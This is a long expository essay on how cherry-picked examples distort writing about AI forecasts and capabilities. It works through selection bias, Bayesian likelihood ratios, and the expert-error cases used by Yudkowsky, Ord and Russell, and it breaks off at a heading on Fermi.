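# Cherry-Picked Examples in Writing About AI's History and Capabilities

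## What cherry-picking is and what an example can show

Cherry-picking means presenting cases that favour a claim and leaving out comparable cases that do not, whether deliberately or not. It is easy to do when writing about artificial intelligence, because the field's roughly seventy years of forecasts, demonstrations and disappointments include examples that support opposite conclusions.

One history of AI goes like this. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but that didn't happen. In the late 1980s a bubble of hype burst, followed by what the historian Thomas Haigh calls the real AI winter.

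Another history begins in 1961, when the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation takes intuition and that computers cannot have any. People now read machine translations every day. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research in all but two universities, but the government restored the money in the next decade. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away, and admits he should have taken more seriously the possibility that it would come soon.

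Every sentence in both histories is true, but someone who read only one of them would expect either that promises about AI will fail or that doubts about it will prove wrong.

A single survey can supply examples for opposing accounts of AI's progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews forecasts that 352 AI experts made in 2016. The panel was 90% sure that AI would have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the article, but it hadn't. The panel also thought AI would probably be writing high-school history essays in 2023, and it was. Angry Birds was the only miss among the forecasts reviewed, so an essayist who quoted it alone to show that experts overpromise would badly mislead readers, even though the quotation was accurate.

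### Populations, selection rules and denominators

The population is all the cases a claim is about, including those the writer chose as examples. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a teaching guide for social scientists, has students identify the population before they choose any cases. For the claim that early researchers thought AGI was close, the population is the researchers of the time, most of whom nobody quotes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches humans across most intellectual work; definitions vary.) Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Some colleagues shared Simon and Minsky's optimism, but more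 disagreed, at least by 1972, when some of the early enthusiasm may already have worn off.

A selection rule is the procedure, stated or unstated, that someone used to choose the cases in a text. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues state theirs in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gathered predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues, and they tested whether willingness to take part had skewed the answers. An essayist with five quotations seldom states a rule. Selection bias is the error that arises when the way someone chose the cases is connected with what the cases show. For example, choosing quotations because they are funny tends to leave out forecasts that came true, since those are rarely funny.

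Then there is the denominator, the number of cases or attempts among which the writer found the ones in the text. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), a blog essay, opens with a long run of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse. The author then admits to having picked the profession more or less at random and to knowing of no evidence that its members behave worse than anyone else. With enough cardiologists, the stories will exist. The essay's other example comes from Alyssa Vance, who coined the phrase "Chinese robber fallacy". China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand were a robber, someone hostile to the Chinese could cite a million true cases and still have shown nothing about how the Chinese compare with other people. Reciting them at one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, would take more than seven months.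 (The essay gives four, which is about right for reciting around the clock.)

The robber case is more troubling than generalising from one example, the mistake people usually warn against, because adding more examples does not fix it. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with police brutality: a reader who has heard some number of terrible stories, and who believes that the United States has 100,000 police officers, should cut the implied rate to a fifth on learning that there are 500,000. Many readers, however, have no estimate of the number of officers to correct.

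### What one case can settle

An existence claim is a claim that something has happened or can happen, and one sound example proves it. "A computer can beat the world chess champion" is an existence claim. Deep Blue proved it by defeating Garry Kasparov in 1997, and losses by other programs don't change that. The same match was also the single counterexample needed to refute the claim that a machine would never beat the champion.

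"AI systems match people on most benchmarks" is a frequency claim, a claim about how often something happens or what is typical. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One benchmark on which a system matches people doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because the system may fall short on all the others. Testing the claim requires a representative sample of benchmarks, which first requires some agreement about which benchmarks the claim covers.

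A claim about a trend needs even more evidence. One example is the claim that the time horizon of AI systems is growing faster than it used to. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. One system's time horizon can't show a growth rate, and two systems' time horizons give only one rate. To show that growth has sped up, a writer needs at least three measurements made in the same way, and preferably many more, because measurement error can make growth across three points appear to speed up or slow down. Vivid cases can even lead people to overlook a trend in the opposite direction. Slate Star Codex quotes American Enterprise Institute figures showing that 58% of likely US voters in one poll believed there was a "war on police", in a year on track to have fewer officers shot dead than any since 1887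 except 2013.

Existence claims differ from frequency and trend claims because they rest on a different kind of reasoning. An existence claim follows deductively from its example, and adding facts can't make a valid deduction invalid. Frequency and trend claims rest on induction, so new facts can overturn a conclusion that the old ones supported. For this reason, the Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, classes one-sidedness as a fallacy of inductive reasoning. Such reasoning is subject to a "Total Evidence Requirement," which means the reasoner must consider all the relevant evidence, not just the helpful part.

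Essays on AI often shift from one kind of claim to another without marking the change. "Experts have been badly wrong about what computers could do" is an existence claim, and a few cases prove it. But "so we should discount the experts who doubt this forecast" depends on how often such doubts turn out wrong, which a few cases don't show. Skeptics can make the same shift, from "AI researchers have promised too much before" to "so this promise will fail too".

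Even an existence claim needs a sound example. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth if it had the right equipment. Muehlhauser contrasts this with the AI historian Daniel Crevier's judgment that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". A researcher Darrach had visited said that the laboratory was changing computers at the time and never gave him a demonstration. If Shakey had been able to do what Darrach wrote, his claim would have held no matter how many other robots could not do the same.

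### Illustration

Writers can also legitimately use examples to explain a claim whose support lies elsewhere. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, does this in explaining why early dates for human-level AI are published more often than late ones. One cause is that people who compile forecasts may record "AI will arrive by this date" as a prediction and ignore "AI will not arrive by this date". The page illustrates this with a bet between Ray Kurzweil, who said a computer would pass the Turing test (which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and Mitch Kapor, who said none would. The compilers of one dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

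The bet makes the mechanism easy to grasp but doesn't show how much it matters. To estimate that, AI Impacts compares public statements with surveys, whose respondents answer whether or not they have something striking to say. The median date from surveys is later, by less than a decade on what the group calls a very rough estimate. Readers can test any example by removing it from the argument. If the claim then loses its support, the example was evidence rather than illustration, and readers need to know how the writer found it.

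### How a one-sided set comes about without dishonesty

Few people who cherry-pick set out to deceive. A writer with a thesis looks for support, finds it, and stops looking. But the way people search can bias a collection even when they are trying to find everything. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI that contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gathered. He traced 46 of them to three groups: 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's co-founders belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he declined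 to draw strong conclusions from this one.

Memory also affects which examples people use, since they retain what is vivid. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by ranking genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Most of the rest described how hard it was to get even narrow programs to work, and near the end the AI researcher Patrick Winston expressed worry about "romantic expectations". The same article can therefore become an example of hype or of caution, depending on which part a reader remembers.

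Copying examples from an earlier list saves work, but it also repeats the first author's choices. McCreary's *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* and the website Boys Who Cried AI both begin with the same two quotations from Simon, the chess forecast and a forecast that machines would within twenty years do any work a man can do. Both date the second forecast to 1965. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and includes the continuation, in which Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of job, including some manual work and face-to-face services. Neither list includes that passage. The lists may share a source, or each compiler may have found the quotation independently. Either way, two lists with the same opening examples should not count as two independent searches of the record.

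Some of the bias exists before a writer chooses any examples, because only some people recorded their views. AI Impacts illustrates this with a thought experiment in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will describe a world without it and probably not discuss it. Someone who later collected their forecasts would find only five, centred on the 2020s, though the ten authors' expectations centre on 2050. Something like this may have happened in the field's early years. Most publications of that time gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most early AI scientists were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write down their views.

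Selection also affects who becomes an expert. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI, and even more likely to work on AGI. In the dataset AI Impacts examined, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median among other AI researchers. This gap is weaker evidence of selection bias than it seems because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, AGI researchers might simply know more. A well-run survey of AI researchers would not remove this bias, since its respondents had already chosen the field.

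Histories can inherit the same fault from their sources. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it are said to have collapsed. Haigh disputes that the 1970s were one. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him, he thinks the idea came mainly from insiders at a few privileged laboratories that were losing easy government money. If he is right, later writers mistook the experience of the people whose recollections are best known for that of the whole field.

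### Selecting on the outcome, and two related errors

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in the way the writer wants to explain or predict. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to how they had turned out. She reached a different conclusion from the original all three times. McCreary's list is an example from AI, and he openly describes it as a list of predictions that proved far too optimistic. The list can't help readers calibrate their expectations of current forecasts, as he says such misjudgments do, because it leaves out every forecast that came true. Its failure rate would be 100% even if most forecasts had been right.

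Survivorship bias is the special case in which failures are missing from the evidence before anyone examines it. The textbook chapter *Selection bias* gives the standard example. Abraham Wald studied records of damage to bombers that had returned from their missions, and advised putting armour where those planes showed no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Similarly, a writer who judges the AI industry of the 1980s by R1, a program that by 1986 was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year, is judging it by a survivor, when hundreds of companies were building AI products by 1988.

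The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is named after a man who fires at a barn, paints a target around the tightest cluster of holes and claims to be a marksman. An essayist commits it by looking at what AI systems have recently done and only then deciding which feats were signs that AGI is approaching, or which failures prove it is distant.

### A bad argument for a true conclusion

A conclusion backed by selected examples may still be true. Rejecting a claim because one argument for it is bad is itself a fallacy, usually called the argument from fallacy or the fallacy fallacy. The philosopher Peter Suber argues in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy* that a one-sided case is faulty because it is incomplete. Its premises may all be true and relevant, but they are not enough to justify a judgment. The omitted arguments may be stronger than the ones given, or they may be weak, and nobody can tell without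 examining them. A critic who alleges cherry-picking therefore needs to identify comparable cases that the writer left out. The charge becomes serious when including those cases would change what the evidence supports.

Muehlhauser went back to the stock quotations about early AI and judged that writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of them. Minsky had even denied making one of the most famous. Muehlhauser still concluded, from the histories of the field and from other forecasts he had read in context, that hype about AI had been real and had peaked between 1956 and 1973.

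## How much a selected example proves, and how much readers think it proves

An argument from selected examples can have a true conclusion, but that leaves open how much the examples add to the case for it. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, lets a reader put a number on this. One form of the rule compares two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

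The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it can't help us choose between the two hypotheses, however vivid it is.

### Four spectacular errors

Suppose an essayist writes, "I found four spectacular expert errors." In each case, an expert said a technology was impossible or far off and was soon proved wrong. The essayist wants readers to conclude that such denials are unreliable. Consider two hypotheses: that 50% of all such denials fail spectacularly, and that 1% do.

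If the essayist drew four denials at random and all four had failed, that is very strong evidence that denials often fail. The probability of that result is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, if half of all denials fail, and 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if 1% do, so the likelihood ratio is about 6 million in favor of the 50% hypothesis. Even a reader who began by thinking the 1% hypothesis a thousand times more probable should now think the 50% hypothesis about 6,000 times more probable. A random sample this small can distinguish between two hypotheses when their predicted failure rates are this far apart.

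Now suppose the essayist went through 1,000 denials looking for failures and printed four. The evidence is then that at least four of the 1,000 failed, since the essayist could have written the same sentence after finding ten failures or 500. If each denial fails independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k failures among n denials:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

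Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 1,000 denials and a 1% failure rate, the formula gives probabilities of 0.00004 for no failures, 0.0004 for one, 0.0022 for two and 0.0074 for three. These add up to 0.01, so the probability of four or more is 0.99. If half of all denials fail, four or more failures are practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1, so the essay should barely change what the reader believes.

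The result changes again if the essayist had only 20 denials to search. The probability of at least four failures is 0.0000426 with a 1% failure rate and 0.9987 with a 50% failure rate, which is about 23,000 times higher. The examples are therefore strong evidence for the higher rate, even though they are just as hand-picked as the ones from the pool of 1,000.

| Denials searched | Chance of four or more failures if 1% fail | Chance if 50% fail | Likelihood ratio |
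|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0625 | 6,250,000 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.9987 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 0.018 | almost 1 | 54 |
| 300 | 0.35 | almost 1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | almost 1 | 1.01 |

The correct row depends on how many denials the essayist actually went through. Someone with a book of 1,000 denials who read the first 100 and stopped belongs in the row for 100, provided that the book's order had nothing to do with which denials failed. Someone who copied four failures from a list belongs in the row for the number of denials the list's compiler searched, which may be far more than the essayist realizes. The same arithmetic applies to the best of many test scores and to a striking output chosen from many attempts.

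Readers usually don't know how many denials an essayist searched, and even a mild suspicion that the search was wide greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the essayist searched 20 denials, but allows a 10% chance that it was 1,000. If only 1% of denials fail, the probability of finding the four examples is about 0.1, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of the wide search. The likelihood ratio falls from 23,000 to about 10. An essayist who searched only 20 denials therefore has a good reason to tell readers so.

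A lenient definition of "spectacular" has a similar effect. If it raises the apparent failure rate under the second hypothesis from 1% to 5%, the ratio for a pool of 20 drops to about 63. The calculation also assumes that denials fail independently. If four physicists repeated a colleague's mistaken opinion, their four errors would count for little more than one as evidence.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether there will be a clear warning before AGI both cite confident denials that proved wrong, using the same few cases from the history of flight and nuclear physics. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a blogger who posts as MichaelA guesses that neither writer chose the cases at random. They may have looked for failures, known of some from earlier searches by themselves or others, or picked suitable ones from the many cases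 they remembered. MichaelA judges that people looking for four such failures would be almost as likely to find them if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. He would think differently if four forecasts drawn at random had all failed as clearly.

Much of what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to establish still stands despite his criticism, and he largely agrees with them. The four cases would matter a great deal to a reader who initially thought that experts are almost certainly right. One sound counterexample is enough to refute someone who thinks that experts' confident denials are never wrong, however long it took to find. Ord also argues that the record of such denials isn't good enough to bet our lives on. If a 1% chance of error is already too high for that bet, his argument doesn't depend on whether the failure rate is 1% or 50%.

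An author can also get more from selected cases by narrowing the claim until the pool is small and countable. If an essayist finds four failures among 20 denials, the failure rate in that pool is at least 20%, however the essayist found them. Four failures don't set a useful minimum for the rate if the number of denials is unknown. A handful of cases can therefore give real support to a claim about the most prominent denials of the most important inventions, if the author settles the list of inventions first.

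### The procedure behind a true statement

Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the general principle in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave facts out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do carry blue stamps more often than empty ones. If buyers simply updated their beliefs after each true statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make them believe anything.

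Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two times in three. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to report.

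The probability that the coin favours heads varies widely with how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them whatever they showed, the odds rise to 8 to 1 and the probability to 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds fall to 1 to 16 and the probability to about 6%. If the speaker wants people to believe the coin favours heads, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%. The announcement is weak evidence in that case because a coin that favours heads produces at least three in 99.7% of runs, and a coin that favours tails still does so in 70%.

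The same thing happens in the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host always opens door two, regardless of what is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. The contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases, and needs to know the host's procedure to learn anything useful from it.

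In writing about AI, a quotation is the equivalent of the empty room. When an author quotes an expert's foolish prediction, the reader has observed that this author, out of everything available, chose to print it. Yudkowsky's advice is to update on that choice, which is a different fact from the expert having made the prediction.

He also warns against using this as an excuse to ignore every inconvenient argument. A blue stamp is still evidence after the buyer learns that a salesman pointed it out. People who already know a debate well have less reason to worry about selection, because they know the strongest points on their own side and the new argument gives them no reason to expect others they haven't seen. Yudkowsky's caution about selected evidence is mainly for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, which includes many readers of popular essays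 on AI.

### What an author's silence reveals

In a comment below his essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's belief should change while a clever arguer is talking. It starts at 50% and rises with each good point, including the first, because that point rules out the possibility that the arguer had none. When the arguer says "Therefore...", belief drops sharply, because it rested partly on the expectation of more points and he has no more to make.

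The list of four expert errors can work the same way. If the essayist searched 1,000 denials and printed every spectacular failure, then the other 996 did not fail spectacularly, which is overwhelming evidence for the 1% hypothesis over the 50% one. In a pool of 20, a complete list of four failures still favours the 50% hypothesis, but by about 112 to 1 instead of 23,000 to 1. Few essayists claim that their list is complete, and many stop at four to avoid boring readers.

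A weak example can push a careful reader away from the author's conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, models arguments as points scattered around an average that the reader is trying to estimate. In an unselected sample, a point below the reader's current estimate lowers it, but if the reader thinks someone has withheld some of the points, the same low point can raise it. This is because someone who offers a feeble objection to a belief has presumably looked for a better one and not found one.

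MichaelA applies this reasoning to the historical cases. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all used cases from the same set of four to make similar points, and he finds each case less clear than it first appears. He suggests this may be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, but he thinks it more likely that the three were influenced by one another or by a shared source.

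Someone arguing from a large enough pool of cases will never run out of examples. In his Slate Star Codex essay on cardiologists, Scott Alexander calculates that the United States would have about two murders of police officers a week even if officers were murdered only as often as everyone else. That is enough to keep the subject in the news indefinitely. He suggests that readers ask whether the rate is rising or falling, how it compares with the rate for other people, and whether it still seems frightening once calculated.

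### When a rational reader cannot be misled

Economists have studied whether readers can work out what a biased source has withheld. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analyse a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. Those people can withhold information, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they provide. Milgrom and Roberts find that a sufficiently capable decision-maker may not need competition between these parties, which was conventionally thought to bring out all the relevant information.

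Suppose a writer has ten old forecasts, seven of which failed, and wants forecasters to look as bad as possible. The writer can leave forecasts out but can't falsify them. A reader who knows all this except how many forecasts failed will assume that any forecast missing from the essay came true. If the writer prints only four failures, the reader will conclude that six forecasts succeeded, when only three did. The writer therefore does best by printing all seven failures, and the reader learns the exact record even though the only source is hostile to forecasters.

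The result depends on the demanding assumption that the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the interested parties' preferences. In the example, the reader has to know that there were ten forecasts and which way the writer leans. A reader who doesn't know whether the writer had ten forecasts or 10,000 can't tell how many are missing, and so can't draw the inference. Essays on AI rarely give readers the information they need to solve this pool-size problem.

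Hearing from the other side may not help such a reader either. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Yudkowsky has a similar reservation about courtrooms. He writes that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more than two sides. Someone who reads one essay by an AI enthusiast and one by a sceptic may learn about the triumphs from the first and the embarrassments from the second. Neither writer has much reason to mention forecasts that were roughly right about unremarkable progress, and those may be most of the record.

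*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart of projected lifetime costs that favours one model. The ideal buyer in the theory would wonder what other charts the salesman had and why he chose this one.

### Whether readers discount selected evidence

An early experiment suggests that an example can sway many people even when they are told it is atypical. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) gave participants a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told one group that she was typical of welfare recipients, told another that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook figure based on the study, reports that a single vivid story of someone abusing the system made attitudes toward welfare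 less positive, whether participants had heard that the person was typical or atypical.

Participants who knew that the case was atypical had no good reason to think worse of welfare recipients in general. But the experiment measured attitudes toward welfare, which can change for other reasons. One atypical case of abuse proves that abuse is possible, and someone might reasonably think less of a system that permits it. The finding is consistent with people ignoring how an example was selected, but it doesn't separate that mistake from reasonable changes in attitude.

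Any single persuasion experiment also calls for caution. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of meta-analyses, reports a median effect of r = 0.10, where r is a correlation and 0 means no effect. Researchers would need 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the median study had 161. The review covers choices about how to word and present messages, so its figures don't apply directly to the welfare story. They do suggest that much of this literature is made up of studies too small to reliably detect the effects they were meant to detect, and a textbook author choosing among them will naturally prefer a striking result.

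A laboratory experiment with coloured balls tests the mistake more directly, because the task has a correct answer. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) recruited 186 undergraduates at the University of Valencia and divided them into three groups of 62. Each student faced a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, replacing each one after drawing it, and showed the student every red ball drawn but only 10% of the blue ones. After each round, the student guessed how many red balls the urn contained and stated their confidence in the guess. A correct guess in one randomly chosen round paid €10.

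This rule makes every urn look redder than it is. Five draws from an urn with 40 red balls produce two red and three blue on average, but the student sees the two red balls and, on average, only 0.3 of a blue one. About 87% of the balls the student sees are therefore red, though no urn in the experiment was more than 60% red. Even when an urn has only 10 red balls, the student sees roughly as many red as blue.

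One group knew the exact rule, and another knew only that some of the five draws would stay hidden. The last group heard nothing about hidden draws and knew only that they would see between zero and five balls each round.

| What students knew | Share of guesses that the urn had 60 red balls | Share of students who won the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 46.8% |
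| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 38.7% |

About a third of guesses should have been 60. Students who knew the rule came close to that, while the other two groups guessed 60 far too often, and increasingly so as the rounds went on. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Telling students that they were seeing only part of the evidence, but not how the computer had chosen it, did not measurably correct their guesses.

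The students' average confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose over the ten rounds. Yet those in the two uninformed groups had enough information to notice that something was wrong, because they often saw samples that were nearly all red, which random sampling from any of the possible urns would hardly ever produce.

López-Pérez and colleagues explain the guesses by a rule of thumb that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman named "What You See Is All There Is", in which people treat the evidence they see as if it were a random sample of all the evidence. The rule correctly predicted about 60% of guesses in the two uninformed groups. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking followed it more consistently, so their estimates were more inflated. Students with a background in statistics inflated their estimates just as much as those without one. So the mistake doesn't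 seem to come from carelessness or ignorance of statistics.

Treating a selected sample as random may not be strictly irrational. Someone who doesn't know how a sample was chosen has to assume something, and a person who starts out nearly certain that samples are random can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the students simplified the problem because they couldn't calculate with a selection rule they didn't know. Students who knew the rule had an easier task. Five balls were drawn each time, so they knew that every ball they didn't see was blue and only had to count the red ones. López-Pérez and colleagues also expect complexity to matter, citing experiments by Benjamin Enke (2020), so knowing the rule might protect people less when it is complicated.

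Other work has found that people sometimes correct for missing evidence without help. In *Censor Detection*, participants saw a small and possibly biased sample, then drew what they thought the whole population looked like. They sometimes filled in missing data, either where observations were sparse or where the sample clashed with the shape they expected. Drawing the whole population may prompt people to look for gaps, whereas participants in the urn task only had to give a number. Expecting a particular shape also helps. Someone who expects heights to form a single hump can see that the middle is missing, but few readers have a comparable expectation about how expert predictions about technology usually turn out.

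Guessing the colours of balls is very different from reading about AI, and the experiment had only one session for each group. Readers of essays also have some advantages over the students, since they can look up other cases and may know the author's opinions. But like the students who did worst, they usually aren't told how the examples were selected or how many they haven't seen. An essayist who admits that the examples are "of course selective" gives readers roughly the warning that failed in Valencia. Writing "I checked all 20 predictions in this book, and these four failed" would tell them both the selection rule and the total, so they could work out the failure rate themselves.

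## Stories of experts who said it could not be done

Readers who can't find out how an author chose the examples can still check whether each one happened as described and compare the whole group with a wider record. Both checks are possible for the short list of expert errors about flight and nuclear energy that Yudkowsky, Ord and Russell drew on. Yudkowsky's essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, circulated in October 2017. Ord used most of the same cases in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, and Russell has used one. MichaelA reviewed the list in *Failures in technology forecasting?* in 2020.

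### What the authors infer from the cases

Yudkowsky argues against putting off work on AGI safety until AGI is clearly close. His title alludes to a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the fire. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that nothing will serve as such an alarm for AGI before AGI is running.

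One of his premises is a claim about historical frequency. He writes that key technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they appear, to the public, to most scientists and even to scientists in the inner circle. He adds that a forecast of fifty years doesn't mean the technology will arrive in two, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that not seeing how to build something feels the same fifty years ahead as two years ahead, so an expert's report of that feeling is little evidence about the date (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

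Testing this would require collecting what experts said about technologies that were about to arrive, as Yudkowsky does, and about technologies that were still far off. In a discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the forum MetaFilter, one reader asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Premature promises don't refute Yudkowsky, because experts who err in both directions are still poor guides to timing. But someone who sees only the late denials will conclude that experts are too cautious, rather than that they are bad at judging timing in general.

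Ord's conclusion needs less evidence, because even a low rate of error is enough to support it. He accepts that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, and objects only to betting our lives on them. According to MichaelA, Russell uses his one case to support similar claims.

Much of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on historical cases. He describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test on which a recent result had been 50 to 60%. A paper from around that time reached 70%. Yudkowsky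 also cites the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When they were asked the nearly equivalent question about every occupation, they gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. The panel is one more anecdote that Yudkowsky chose, but the survey has a stated sample and is good evidence that these researchers had no settled view of the date.

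### Rutherford's moonshine

Ord writes that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Ord says that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others, "the very next morning".

In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. He pondered it as he walked around London, and the idea came to him as he crossed the road at Southampton Row. He doesn't say that this was the next morning, and Ord acknowledges in a footnote that people dispute the timing. The memoir's editors add two versions of Rutherford's view. In a summary in *Nature*, he calls hopes of power from transmuting atoms "the merest moonshine". In a biography, he says that we can't control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and are "not likely ever to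 be able to do so". But according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford limited his claim to the methods and knowledge of the time. An author can make him sound reckless or careful by choosing which of these to quote.

MichaelA's main objection is that the forecast caused its own failure. Szilard looked for the idea because Rutherford's pessimism irritated him, as Ord says in the same footnote, and wouldn't otherwise have had it then. MichaelA thought this made the error less surprising than "the very next morning" suggests. A commenter replied that it makes the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. And if confident denials regularly provoked people into disproving them, experts would be least reliable about the dangers they dismissed most firmly. MichaelA partly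 agreed, but doubted that forecasts backfire often enough to matter overall. The commenter has the stronger argument as far as Ord's claim goes, since anyone who relied on Rutherford's forecast would have been wrong however Szilard got the idea.

Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford saw the potential for a weapon and hid it. Ord thinks the lesson would be the same, because the public still couldn't have trusted a leading authority. MichaelA would limit the lesson to subjects where experts have a plausible reason to hide their views.

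Szilard's account of the following months supports Ord and Yudkowsky's argument better than the moonshine remark does. Szilard didn't yet know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He couldn't interest other physicists in the chain reaction, and Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. These physicists had heard the right idea from Szilard himself and still saw no reason to pursue it. Invention & Technology also names Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi as sharing Rutherford's opinion. They were all working from the same physics, so their agreement shows that Rutherford's view was normal, but it doesn't count as four more independent failures.

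Rutherford's remark also came nine years before the first reactor ran in 1942, so it isn't strictly an example of Yudkowsky's premise, which is about how things look five years ahead.

An author who wanted to show that people do see technologies coming could cite the same memoir. In 1932 Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1913 novel. Wells placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, which Szilard gives as the correct year, and a world war fought with atomic bombs in 1956. Quoting Wells's success is as selective as quoting Rutherford's failure, because writers have imagined a great many futures and scientists have offered a great many opinions.

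### Fermi's ten percent

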